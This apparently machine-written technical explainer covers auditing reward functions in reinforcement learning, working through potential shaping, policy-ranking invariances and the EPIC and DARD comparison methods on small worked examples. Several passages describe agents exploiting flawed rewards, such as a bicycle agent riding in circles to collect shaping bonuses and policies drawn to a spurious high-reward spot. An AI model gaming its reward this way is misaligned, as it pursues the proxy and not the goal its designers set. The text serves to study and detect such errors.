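# Detecting when reward shaping and reward-model errors distort a learned objective

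## Rewards, policies and what an audit must establish

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent receives a number, the reward, after each action and learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. Designers write a formula for the reward, or fit one to data, so that an agent with a high total also does the job they have in mind. However, an agent can earn a high total without doing that job. Designers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, and when they cannot write the reward down, they estimate it from human behaviour or judgements, which introduces errors. Auditing a reward means checking whether it still favours the behaviour its designers wanted, preferably before anyone trains an agent with it.

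### The terms, on one small example

Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process, a description of step-by-step decisions in which the next situation depends only on the present one and the action the agent takes. *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, uses the example of a robot that collects cans. This example is simple enough to illustrate all the definitions.

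A state is the situation in which the agent has to choose. The robot has two states, high battery and low battery. An action is one of the choices open to the agent. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to base and recharge. The transition dynamics are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action. In this illustration, a search on a high battery leaves it high half of the time and low the other half, waiting leaves the battery unchanged, and recharging fills it. A search on a low battery always drains it, and someone then has to rescue the robot and recharge it.

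The reward function, R(s, a, s′), gives the reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a. The intended reward expresses what the designers want. For the robot, it is 2 for a search on a high battery (two cans), 1 for waiting, 0 for recharging and −3 for a search that ends in a rescue. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it is delayed. With γ = 0.9, a can on the next step counts as 0.9 of a can now, and a can ten steps away counts as about 0.35.

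A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Three policies are enough for the robot. The first searches when the battery is high and recharges when it is low ("search-and-recharge"), the second always waits, and the third always searches.

The return is the discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory, which is one sequence of states and actions. If the robot searches twice, recharges and then searches again, its return over those four steps is 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0 + 0.729 × 2, or about 5.3. Because the battery behaves randomly, the same policy produces different returns on different runs. A policy's value function gives the expected return from each state. Let v be the value of the high-battery state under search-and-recharge. The low-battery state has value 0.9v, since the robot spends one step recharging for no reward. In the high-battery state, the robot earns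 2 by searching and is then equally likely to have a high or a low battery at the next step, so v = 2 + 0.9 × (0.5v + 0.5 × 0.9v). Solving this gives a value of about 13.8 for a high battery and 12.4 for a low one.

The policy ordering ranks all policies by their expected return from the start, usually written J(π). If the robot starts with a high battery, search-and-recharge earns 13.8, always waiting earns 10 and always searching earns 4.5. The full ordering also includes every mixture of these, such as a policy that tosses a coin between searching and waiting. A policy at the top is optimal, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a finite, discounted process always has at least one optimal policy.

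Regret is the return lost, measured by the intended reward, when a designer uses a different reward to choose the policy. Suppose a flawed reward credits every search with two cans and leaves out the rescue. Always searching then earns 2 on every step, for a total of 20, and ranks first. A designer who picks that policy gets an intended return of 4.5 instead of 13.8, so the regret is 9.3.

### Where rewards come from

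The rules of a board game supply the reward, but in many other tasks designers have only a description of what they want. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term reward modelling for turning such a description into a reward function. In the mathematical model of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the agent does not know the reward that expresses the designer's preferences and optimises an approximation to it.

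The approximation can be learned from demonstrations. An expert does the task, and an algorithm looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour scores well (inverse reinforcement learning). However, many rewards explain the same behaviour. If an operator steers the can robot by search-and-recharge, any negative reward for searching on a low battery explains that behaviour equally well. But always searching beats always waiting when that reward is −0.1 and does much worse when it is −3, so the demonstrations identify the best policy without determining how the others rank.

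Another way is to learn the reward from human comparisons. A person sees two trajectories, or two chatbot answers, and picks the better one. Designers then fit a model, usually a neural network, to predict these choices, and derive a reward from it. The third way is regression on labels, where someone assigns a number to each of a set of individual steps and a model learns to predict those numbers.

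These methods can give very different results on the same task. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, tested them on a simulated maze in which a point has to get round a wall to a goal. They had the intended reward in code and scored every policy by it. A policy trained directly on the intended reward scored −5.19 (higher is better). Policies trained on the regression reward and the comparison reward scored −5.47 and −5.57, while those trained on two rewards learned from demonstrations scored −27.3 and −30.7. The labels and comparisons came from a program with access to the intended reward, so they were cleaner than human raters would supply, and the regression and comparison methods would probably score worse with human data.

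Designers also change rewards on purpose. The most natural reward for reaching a goal is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, but an agent that wanders at random may hardly ever receive the 1. Yu and colleagues describe the usual remedy of replacing this sparse signal with one based on distance to the goal, so that the agent gets feedback at every step on whether it is getting closer. This reshaping speeds up learning and sometimes makes it possible at all.

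### What the audit asks

R is the intended reward and R̂ is the reward the designers have. An audit must establish whether R̂ ranks policies as R does, meaning that for any two policies, R̂ gives the first a higher expected return exactly when R does.

This standard is demanding. A reward that ranks two policies of almost equal merit in the wrong order fails it, even though the mistake does little harm, so regret matters as well as whether the reward passes. Requiring agreement only on the best policy would be too lax, because if the environment changes and that policy is no longer available, the agent's choice depends on how the reward ranks the rest.

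An audit of a trained policy must establish how much regret the policy has, but low regret does not show that the reward is sound. In the maze experiment, the method that learned rewards from demonstrations trained a policy alongside each reward, and these companion policies did fine, scoring −5.43 and −5.05. When Gleave and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on the finished rewards, those policies scored −27.3 and −30.7. The researchers think the learned rewards were reasonable on the steps that the companion policies took and wrong on the steps that a policy takes when it starts training.

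When an agent behaves badly, the cause may be reward shaping, reward learning, or policy training.

Shaping can alter the objective. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at the goal. To encourage it, a designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward then gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so riding back and forth gains a point every two steps. Without discounting, this eventually exceeds the reward for reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who ran into this problem in 1998 on a harder bicycle task. They rewarded driving towards the goal but did not punish driving away from it, and their agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance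 Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to extra rewards that are not potential-based, meaning that they cannot be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state.

A learned reward can be wrong even if nobody has reshaped it. The can robot's flawed reward is an example. If the data contain no searches on a low battery, a fitted model has no examples of rescues and may well give them the same reward as ordinary searches.

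Finally, a policy can fall short even when the reward is sound. If training stalls and the robot ends up always waiting, its designers lose 3.8. It matters which of these failures has happened, because more training on the intended reward would raise the robot from 10 towards 13.8, while more training on the flawed reward would lower it to 4.5.

### Three basic checks

The easiest check uses held-out data. Designers fit the reward model on some of the labels or comparisons and measure its error on the rest. With comparisons, the error is the share of pairs in which the model scores the rejected option higher. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes RewardBench, which tests the reward models behind chatbots this way. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposed a related measure for whole trajectories, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person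 ranks the trajectories in each pair, and the coefficient measures how well those rankings agree with the ones given by the reward's returns. When there are no ties, it is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so 8 agreements in 10 pairs give 0.6. It ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for full agreement. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the full formula, with a correction for ties.

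The weakness is that held-out data resemble the training data, but a policy moves away from that data as it trains. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that optimising a reward necessarily shifts the distribution of situations the policy encounters, and the learned reward may no longer match the intended one there. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called "Mirage" to show how bad this can get. It equals the intended reward everywhere in the maze except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random movement rarely reaches that spot and an expert's route avoids it, so Mirage looks almost perfect when tested on steps from either. Policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4.

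The second check is to train a policy on the learned reward and observe its behaviour, which is what people ultimately care about. Training can also expose errors in the reward by leading the policy to exploit them. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) rejects this check for its own long tasks because training any policy takes a lot of compute and finding an optimal one is intractable. It instead uses the alignment coefficient, which covers how a reward ranks all the trajectories in a test set, not just the top few. The paper says this is a reasonable substitute only if the test set is large and varied. A poor result from a trained policy may also come from either the reward or the training, and a good result may be due to luck in the environment.

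The third check compares the two reward functions directly, so any difference it finds comes from the rewards and not from policy training. Gleave and colleagues believed theirs was the first method to quantify this difference. Skalse and colleagues followed with a family of such measures, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) is a more recent example. The comparison needs a reference, but outside benchmarks the intended reward is rarely available as a function. Gleave and colleagues suggest two substitutes. One is a reward model that benchmark builders fit to a much larger body of human data. The other is to compare several learned rewards with one another and put more trust in those that cluster together, though models with the same errors would cluster too.

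### Why plain subtraction fails

L2 distance, the obvious way to compare two reward functions, doesn't reliably show whether they rank policies the same way. It is the square root of the summed squared differences between their values at each step. Skalse and colleagues show in a footnote that it fails in both directions. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant multiplies every return by the same constant, so the policy ordering stays the same, but a large enough constant makes the original and scaled rewards as far apart as one likes. Shrinking a reward towards zero brings it as close as one likes to its own negative, although the two rank policies in opposite orders.

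For example, the can robot has five state-action pairs if it never recharges on a high battery, and the intended reward assigns them 2, 1, −3, 1 and 0. Multiplying this reward by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards that are only 0.008 apart. The table compares three other rewards with the intended one. Its last column gives the distance after dividing each reward by its size, so the largest possible value is 2.

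| Reward | Effect on the policy ordering | Plain distance from the intended reward | Distance after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reward × 100 | None | 383 | 0 |
| Intended reward × −0.001 | Reverses it | 3.9 | 2 |
| Flawed reward that leaves out the rescue | Always searching goes from last to first | 5.0 | 1.41 |

By plain distance, the harmless reward is by far the worst and the one that reverses the policy ordering is the best. Rescaling fixes this but does not correct for shaping. Potential shaping with Φ = 10 for a high battery and Φ = 0 for a low one leaves the policy ordering unchanged, yet the rescaled distance (with rewards averaged over the next state) is 1.76, which is larger than the flawed reward's distance. A direct comparison therefore has to identify and remove the changes that don't affect the ordering first.

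## Which changes to a reward leave the ranking of policies intact

In a fixed environment, three kinds of change to a reward leave the ranking of policies intact: multiplying the reward by a positive number, adding potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Every other change reorders at least some policies. Shaping that is harmless in theory sometimes changes what an agent learns because the assumptions in the proofs don't always hold in practice.

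In an example smaller than the can robot, the agent is always in one of two states, X or Y, and each action chooses the next state. The discount factor is 0.5. The intended reward is 1 for landing in Y and 0 for landing in X, so the best policy is to go to Y and stay there. The table compares this reward with two altered versions. One uses potential shaping with Φ(X) = 0 and Φ(Y) = 4, which adds 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 2 to the reward for moving from X to Y and 0.5 × 4 − 4 = −2 to the reward for staying in Y. The other adds a bonus of 3 for moving from X to Y and changes nothing else.

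| Move | Intended reward | Shaped reward | One-way bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X to Y | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Y to Y | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Y to X | 0 | −4 | 0 |

The shaped reward preserves the ranking of policies, though a designer comparing these columns would probably distrust it because it penalizes the agent for staying in Y, which is what the agent should do. The one-way bonus does not preserve the ranking, even though it matches the intended reward on three of the four moves.

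### Why potential shaping cancels out

Suppose the agent passes through states s0, s1, s2 and so on. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0) on the first step and γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1) on the second, and the return discounts each addition by one more factor of γ than the last. The additions sum to

(γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)) + (γ²Φ(s2) − γΦ(s1)) + (γ³Φ(s3) − γ²Φ(s2)) + …

The discounted shaping reward an agent gains by entering a state is lost when it leaves, so the shaping rewards form a telescoping sum. After T steps, only γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s0) remains. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, γ^TΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s0).

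The shaped return of an endless trajectory is therefore the original return minus Φ(s0). Averaging over trajectories gives J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s0)], where E is the average over starting states. The policy does not affect the starting state, so the shift is the same for every policy and the ranking does not change. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also prove this state by state. Shaping lowers the value of each state s, and of every action available there, by Φ(s), so the differences between action values do not change.

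The next table gives the returns of three policies that start in Y.

| Policy, starting in Y | Intended reward | Shaped reward | One-way bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Y | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Alternate between X and Y | 0.67 | −3.33 | 2.67 |
| Go to X and stay there | 0 | −4 | 0 |

For an agent that starts in Y, each shaped return is the intended return minus Φ(Y), which is 4. For an agent that starts in X, where the potential is 0, the two returns are equal. The best policy's intended return is 2 from either state, but its shaped return is 2 from X and −2 from Y. Shaped returns are therefore only comparable between policies that start in the same state.

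### Why no other bonus is always safe

With the one-way bonus, an agent in Y gets a higher return by alternating between the states than by staying. Alternating gives a reward of 4 on every second step, for a return of 0.5 × 4 + 0.125 × 4 + … = 2.67, while staying returns 2. Under the intended reward, alternating from Y returns only 0.67 of the 2 available, so the regret is 1.33. For an agent that starts in X, the regret is 0.67.

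A smaller bonus may leave the best policy unchanged. Starting from Y, the value of alternating is two thirds of the total reward for moving from X to Y, so staying in Y remains best as long as that reward is below 3. The ranking of the other policies still changes. Suppose the bonus raises the reward for the move to 2.5, and compare alternating with a policy that leaves Y with probability 0.4 on each step and then stays in X for good. Under the intended reward, alternating is worse, with a value of 0.67 against 0.86. With the bonus, it is better, at 1.67 against 0.86. The agent would still learn the right policy here, but the reward would fail a check of the whole ranking.

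Ng and colleagues showed that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under any transition dynamics and any intended reward. Any other added term changes the optimal policy in some environment, so potential shaping is the only safe addition for a designer who knows nothing about the environment.

A proof in *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) helps show why the result holds in this direction too. If a bounded added term gives all infinite trajectories from the same state the same total, it must be potential shaping. Any other bounded term therefore gives different totals to some pair of trajectories from the same state. If those totals differ by 3, an intended reward could favour the trajectory with the smaller total by 1, and adding the term would put the other trajectory ahead by 2.

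The proof by Ng and colleagues allows any state to lead to any other, but designers usually know more than that about the environment. In a grid of rooms, a designer may be unsure where the walls are and still know that the agent can't jump from one end to the other. Jenner and colleagues show that in many cases this knowledge doesn't make more bonuses safe. Potential shaping remains the only safe addition as long as, whenever a state might lead to two different next states, the designer can't rule out that different actions lead to them.

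Their paper also gives a test for whether an added term is potential shaping. The test compares the term's discounted totals on two-step routes that start in the same state and end in the same state. Potential shaping adds the same total to each route, because the total depends only on the endpoints. In the two-state example, an agent can get from X back to X by staying put twice or by going through Y. The shaping term adds 0 on the first route and 2 + 0.5 × (−4) = 0 on the second, so it passes. The one-way bonus adds 0 and 3, so it fails.

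If any two moves out of the same state can be followed by moves that meet again in a common state, as they can here, then passing the test on every such pair of routes proves that the term is a potential. The test takes little work when the designers have kept the extra reward separate from the original. It is less useful for a learned reward, where the added term is the difference between the learned reward and an intended reward that perhaps nobody has written down.

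### The full list for a known environment

The result of Ng and colleagues identifies changes that are safe under any transition dynamics. A designer who knows the dynamics can safely make more changes, because only the average reward of each action in a given state matters. In the can robot's case, searching on a high battery gives a reward of 2 whether the battery stays high or drains, and each happens half of the time. Suppose the designers instead give 4 if the battery stays high and 0 if it drains. The average is still 2, so every policy has the same expected return. This kind of change is called next-state redistribution, and it also allows any reward on transitions that never happen. STARC, the paper by Skalse and colleagues, takes the idea from *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and others.

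Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of potential shaping, with Φ(s) = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, since γΦ − Φ then equals c. It is therefore not a fourth harmless change in addition to shaping, redistribution and positive scaling.

Skalse and Abate prove that, for given transition dynamics and a given discount factor, two rewards order policies the same way if and only if some combination of potential shaping, next-state redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state. Under those assumptions, two rewards that order policies the same way for one starting distribution do so for every starting distribution.

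It is easy to see that the three changes are harmless. The argument that nothing else is harmless goes roughly as follows.

1. For any policy, count how often it makes each transition, discounting later ones. The policy's expected return is the sum of these counts multiplied by the rewards. The return is therefore a linear function of the counts, and any mixture of two policies' counts belongs to some policy.
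2. If two linear functions rank all the points of such a set in the same way, one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So J₂ = c·J₁ + d for some positive c.
3. The reward D = R₂ − c·R₁ then gives every policy the same return. Since the agent can reach every state, each state s must have a value v(s) under D that is the same for every policy, and so every action in s must be worth v(s).
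4. The average of D for an action in s is therefore v(s) minus γ times the average of v at the next state. With Φ = −v, that is the average of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so D is potential shaping apart from next-state redistribution.

In the two-state example, the theorem compares two numbers for each reward. The first is how much better it is, starting from X, to go to Y and stay there than to remain in X. The second is how much better it is, starting from Y, to go to X and stay there than to remain in Y. Two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when one pair of numbers is a positive multiple of the other. The intended reward gives 2 and −2. The shaped reward also gives 2 and −2, and 100 times the intended reward gives 200 and −200, so both keep the intended ranking. The one-way bonus gives 5 and −2, which is not a multiple of 2 and −2, so it must reorder some policies.

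Many more changes are allowed if only the optimal policies have to stay the same. As Skalse and Abate describe it, each state can be given any new value, provided the rewards are set so that the actions that were optimal reach that value exactly and all other actions fall short of it by any amount. Demonstrations of optimal behaviour therefore give little information about how the remaining policies rank. In every environment except one with a single state and two actions, there are rewards that have the same optimal policies but rank the others differently.

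Demonstrators who sometimes make mistakes reveal more about the reward than those who always act optimally. A common model assumes that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, with probabilities that depend on how much better the actions are. Skalse and Abate show that if demonstrators behave this way, their behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and next-state redistribution. These changes preserve the ranking of policies. However, auditors should expect to find shaping in learned rewards, possibly a lot of it, even if nobody added any, because the data fit the shaped and unshaped versions equally well.

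If two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, then either they order all policies the same way or at least one of them gives every policy the same return. Skalse and others proved this in 2022, according to STARC. So a proxy that ties some policies the intended reward distinguishes must also rank some other pair in the wrong order, unless it gives every policy the same return and is therefore useless.

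This follows from the linearity in step 1. Unless one of two linear functions is constant or they increase in exactly the same directions, there is a direction in which one goes up and the other goes down, and the two rewards rank policies that differ in that direction in opposite orders. The result depends on including every policy, along with all random mixtures. On the three policies in the table above, a reward of 2.5 for the move from X to Y never reverses the intended ranking. A reversal appears once we include a policy that leaves Y only some of the time.

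A reward estimated from data will almost never be exactly equivalent to the intended one, so it will almost always misrank some policies. An auditor therefore learns more from regret than from a pass-or-fail test of equivalence.

### Where the guarantee lapses

**Changed dynamics.** Potential shaping and scaling are harmless under any transition dynamics, but next-state redistribution is harmless only under the dynamics used to compute the averages. Suppose the can robot's battery ages and stays high after only a quarter of its searches. The reward that gives 4 when the battery stays high and 0 otherwise now averages 1 per search, while the intended reward is still 2.

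**Different discount factors.** The shaping terms cancel only if they use the same γ as the agent. If the shaping uses γ and the agent uses γ′, an extra reward of (γ − γ′)Φ(s′) remains on each step. Suppose the shaped two-state reward uses 0.5 and an auditor approves it at that discount factor, but the engineers then train an agent with 0.9. The extra reward is −0.4 × 4 = −1.6 every time the agent lands in Y. The intended reward for landing in Y is 1, so the agent in effect receives −0.6, and its best policy is to go to X and never leave. Under the intended reward with a discount factor of 0.9, that policy is worth 0, while staying in Y is worth 10. With these potentials, the agent prefers X to Y whenever its discount factor exceeds 0.75.

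Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards that are equivalent under one discount factor can be as different as possible under another, however close the two factors are, as long as the agent's actions affect where it goes. In their three-state example, the agent can reach the last state directly or through a middle one. A potential of X on the middle state changes the value of the detour by (γ₁ − γ₂)X when the agent uses γ₂ instead of γ₁. Since X can be arbitrarily large, this change can outweigh everything else in the reward.

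This is a worst case, and the distortion is small when the potentials are modest. If the discount factors are 0.99 and 0.995 and no potential exceeds 10 in absolute value, the leftover term is at most 0.05 per step, which an auditor can compare with the size of the ordinary rewards.

**Episodes that end.** The term γ^TΦ(s_T) disappears only if the trajectory never ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which the term changes the best policy. An agent in a state with potential 0 can move to one of two goals, each of which ends the episode. The first goal has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent chooses the wrong goal whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

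Ng and colleagues dealt with the shaping rewards for actions taken in a goal state, but the goal's potential also enters the reward for the step into it. Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the shaping reward on that last step, and explains in this paper why that isn't enough. The sum of shaping rewards then ends at the potential of the state before the goal, which can differ between routes just as much.

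Setting the potential to zero at whichever state the episode ends in keeps the ranking of policies intact. The shaping reward on the last step then cancels whatever the agent gained or lost from earlier changes in potential. The potential must be zero there even if the episode ended only because a time limit ran out. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it without stopping.

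The mistake matters less in longer episodes. With γ = 0.99, the leftover is 37 per cent of the final potential after 100 steps and less than 0.01 per cent after 1,000 steps.

Adding a constant to every reward can change the ranking of policies when episodes can end at different times. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 at the goal, where the episode ends, and 0 everywhere else. If the designer adds 1 to every reward and the discount factor γ is 0.9, an agent that reaches the goal in one step gets a return of 2, while an agent that never reaches it gets 10.

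The same term affects some of the basic checks described earlier. A person who watches one clip of the agent staying in X for a step and another of it staying in Y will prefer the clip in Y. The intended reward gives the clips 0 and 1, but the shaped reward gives them 0 and −1. A test on held-out comparisons would therefore count this as an error, even though the shaped reward ranks policies correctly. Comparisons are a fair test of a shaped reward only if the trajectories start in the same state and either run long enough for the final potential to fade or end where the potential is zero.

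**Potentials that change over time.** Designers sometimes update the potential while the agent is learning, for example when estimating it from data. In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko extended the original result to potentials that depend on time, and Grześ notes that learning with changing potentials works under fairly mild conditions. For the added terms to cancel, the potential the agent gains on entering a state must be the same one it loses on leaving, so each added term has to be γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t), with each state's potential taken at the time the agent is there.

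If the designer instead switches the whole reward function between steps, the shaping terms no longer cancel. Suppose that in the two-state example Φ(Y) is 4 on even steps and 0 on odd steps, and the agent starts in X at step 0. It gains 2 from the shaping when it moves to Y and loses nothing when it leaves on the next step. Alternating is now worth 4, and going to Y and staying is worth 3.33, whereas under the intended reward they are worth 1.33 and 2. Each of the two reward functions is properly shaped, so auditing them separately would not reveal the problem.

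**Bonuses that are not potentials.** The bicycle agent in Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rode in circles because it received a bonus for moving toward the goal but no penalty for moving away, like the one-way bonus in the two-state example. Each lap therefore increased its total reward. Under potential-based shaping without discounting, a lap that ends where it began adds no shaping reward, because its start and end have the same potential. If the potential had been based on distance to the goal, the penalty for riding away would have cancelled the bonus for riding back.

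Robotics has mostly relied on ordinary shaping bonuses, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 study of a humanoid robot learning to walk. The study compares ordinary and potential-based shaping using the same function Φ, such as a measure of how closely the robot tracks a target. Ordinary shaping adds Φ itself to the reward at every step, while potential-based shaping rewards only improvements in Φ. The study found the potential-based terms more robust to changes in their scale. This fits the theory, in which multiplying a potential by ten preserves the ranking of policies, but multiplying an ordinary bonus by ten changes how the agent trades it off against the rest of the reward.

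An ordinary bonus belongs in the intended reward if the designers want what it rewards for its own sake, such as the robot staying upright. An auditor can't tell from the formula whether a term was meant to guide learning or to be part of the goal, and has to ask the designers.

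## Removing shaping before comparing rewards

An auditor usually has to remove the shaping from two rewards without knowing the potential. The standard solution is to convert each reward into a canonical form, which is the same for all equivalent rewards, and then compare the canonical forms.

Shaping lowers every reward for leaving a state s by Φ(s), so the average reward for leaving s also falls by Φ(s), apart from a term that depends on where the agent lands. The methods in this section all use that average to cancel the potential without working out what it was. They differ mainly in which moves they average over.

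### EPIC: averages over random moves

Gleave and colleagues introduced a canonical form in 2020 as part of Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. The auditor supplies the discount factor, a probability distribution over states and another over actions. The auditor must be able to evaluate the reward for any combination of state, action and next state, but doesn't need the transition dynamics. The canonical form is

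C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Lowercase letters stand for the move whose canonical reward the auditor wants to compute. Capital letters stand for random draws: A comes from the action distribution, and S and S′ come independently from the state distribution. The formula combines the reward for the move with the average reward for leaving s′, the average reward for leaving s, and the average reward over all moves.

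To see why the potential cancels, let m be the average potential over the state distribution. Shaping changes the four terms as follows:

- R(s, a, s′) changes by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).
- The average of γR(s′, A, S′) changes by γ²m − γΦ(s′).
- The average of −R(s, A, S′) changes by −γm + Φ(s).
- The average of −γR(S, A, S′) changes by −γ²m + γm.

These changes add up to zero for any potential, as long as the γ in the formula is the one in the shaping.

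In the two-state example, suppose the auditor gives both states and both actions equal probability. The average rewards are then:

| Average reward | Intended reward | Shaped reward | One-way bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| For leaving X | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| For leaving Y | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| Over all moves | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.25 |

("Leaving" includes the move that ends in the same state.) Under the intended reward, the averages for X and Y are equal. Under the shaped reward, Y's average is 4 lower than X's, and 4 is exactly the potential that the shaping gave to Y. For the move from X to Y, the canonical form of the shaped reward is 3 + 0.5 × (−2.5) − 1.5 − 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.5. The other moves work the same way:

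| Move | Intended reward | Shaped reward | One-way bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.625 |
| X to Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.625 |
| Y to Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Y to X | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.125 |

The intended and shaped rewards now match, and staying in Y has a positive reward in both. No rescaling would make the one-way bonus match them, because its values for moves out of X are 13 times its values for moves out of Y.

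EPIC converts a reward to a canonical form by adding potential shaping, in which each state's potential is the average reward for leaving it plus a constant. Policies therefore rank the same under the canonical form as under the original reward, and applying EPIC a second time changes nothing.

The cancellation works for any choice of distributions, but the choice affects how far an error in one reward value spreads. Suppose a learned reward is wrong by λ on the move from x to x′ by action u. Gleave and colleagues show that this changes the shaping EPIC adds by at most λ(1 + γp(x)) × p(u) × p(x′), where p is the probability under the auditor's distributions. In a task with 100 states and 5 actions, all equally likely, and a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 10 on one move shifts the added shaping by at most about 0.02. If the auditor instead gives probability one half to each of x, x′ and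 u, the shift can reach about 3.6. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad distributions.

Because EPIC draws S and S′ independently, it uses rewards for moves that the agent may be unable to make. Gleave and colleagues intended this, because a move that is impossible in training may become possible after deployment. But a learned reward may be badly wrong on such moves.

### DARD: averages over realistic moves

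Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A reward model has never seen anything like this, so its output there is likely to be arbitrary. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, keeps the shape of the EPIC formula but draws next states from a model of the transition dynamics:

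C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a state the agent might reach from s by taking action A, and S″ is a state it might reach from s′. The auditor still chooses the distribution of actions. Wulfe and colleagues cover the possible actions densely because a policy in training may try any of them.

Shaping cancels much as it does in EPIC. Let p be the average potential of the states reachable in one step from s, and q the average for those reachable in one step from s′. Shaping changes the four terms by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), γ²q − γΦ(s′), −γp + Φ(s) and −γ²q + γp, which again sum to zero.

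The last term averages the reward for moving from S′ to S″, even though S″ is drawn from the states reachable from s′, not S′. Drawing S″ from the states reachable from S′ would be more realistic, but it would leave nothing to cancel γ²q. DARD therefore still uses some impossible moves. Suppose an agent moves one square left or right along a line, and the auditor wants the canonical reward for moving from square 3 to square 4. Then S′ is square 2 or 4 and S″ is square 3 or 5, so the average includes a jump from 2 to 5. Wulfe and colleagues accept this because such moves are much closer to real ones than EPIC's random pairs.

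In the two-state example, DARD gives the same canonical forms as EPIC because a random action from either state is equally likely to lead to X or Y.

Unlike EPIC, DARD has the drawback that its output is not, in general, a shaped version of its input. Potential shaping adds a function of s′ and a function of s, whereas DARD's last term depends on both states jointly. Skalse and colleagues, who point this out, leave open whether DARD's output always ranks policies as its input does, and whether rewards that differ by more than shaping can have the same output.

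A small example shows that the ranking can change. An agent starts at X and moves to either Y or Z, where it stays permanently. The discount factor is 0.5, and impossible moves, such as jumping from Y to Z, have a reward of 0. The table gives two rewards and DARD's output, which is the same for both.

| Move | Reward A | Reward B | DARD's output for A and for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
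| X to Z | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Y to Y | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Z to Z | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Under reward A, going to Y returns 2 and going to Z returns 1. Under reward B, going to Y returns 0 and going to Z returns 2. The two rewards disagree about the only choice in the environment, but DARD gives them identical outputs on every move the agent can make. Those outputs make Z the better choice, which reverses reward A's ranking. For the move from X to Y under reward A, DARD's output is 0 + 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. The 1 in the last term is the average of the reward of 2 for staying in Y and the reward of 0 for the impossible jump from Z to Y.

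Skalse and colleagues also note that applying DARD twice can give a different result from applying it once. In this example, applying it to reward A a second time changes the output for X to Y from 0 to −0.5 and the output for X to Z from 0.5 to 0.75. Canonicalization should leave a reward unchanged if it is already in standard form.

Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD also struggles when all the moves available from a state have similar rewards. Suppose a robot's reward is minus its distance to the goal, and it moves a centimetre per time step. DARD removes the local average, leaving differences of about a centimetre, which small errors in a learned reward can easily outweigh. They recommend DARD only for environments where nearby moves have clearly different rewards in at least some places.

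### Value-adjusted levelling: averages over next states too

EPIC and DARD both start from R(s, a, s′) and add terms designed to cancel shaping, so neither removes next-state redistribution. For example, the can robot's original reward is 2 for each search on a high battery, while the redistributed version gives 4 or 0 depending on the outcome. If the auditor gives all states and actions equal probability, EPIC's canonical forms for these two rewards still differ by 2 on each outcome.

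Skalse and colleagues also give a pair of rewards that EPIC treats as different even though they rank policies the same way in every environment. Both rewards are zero except for one action in one state. The first reward is 1 if that action leads to one state and, say, 0.1 if it leads to another, and the second swaps these numbers. Whatever the transition dynamics, both rewards encourage the agent to take that action in that state as often and as early as possible.

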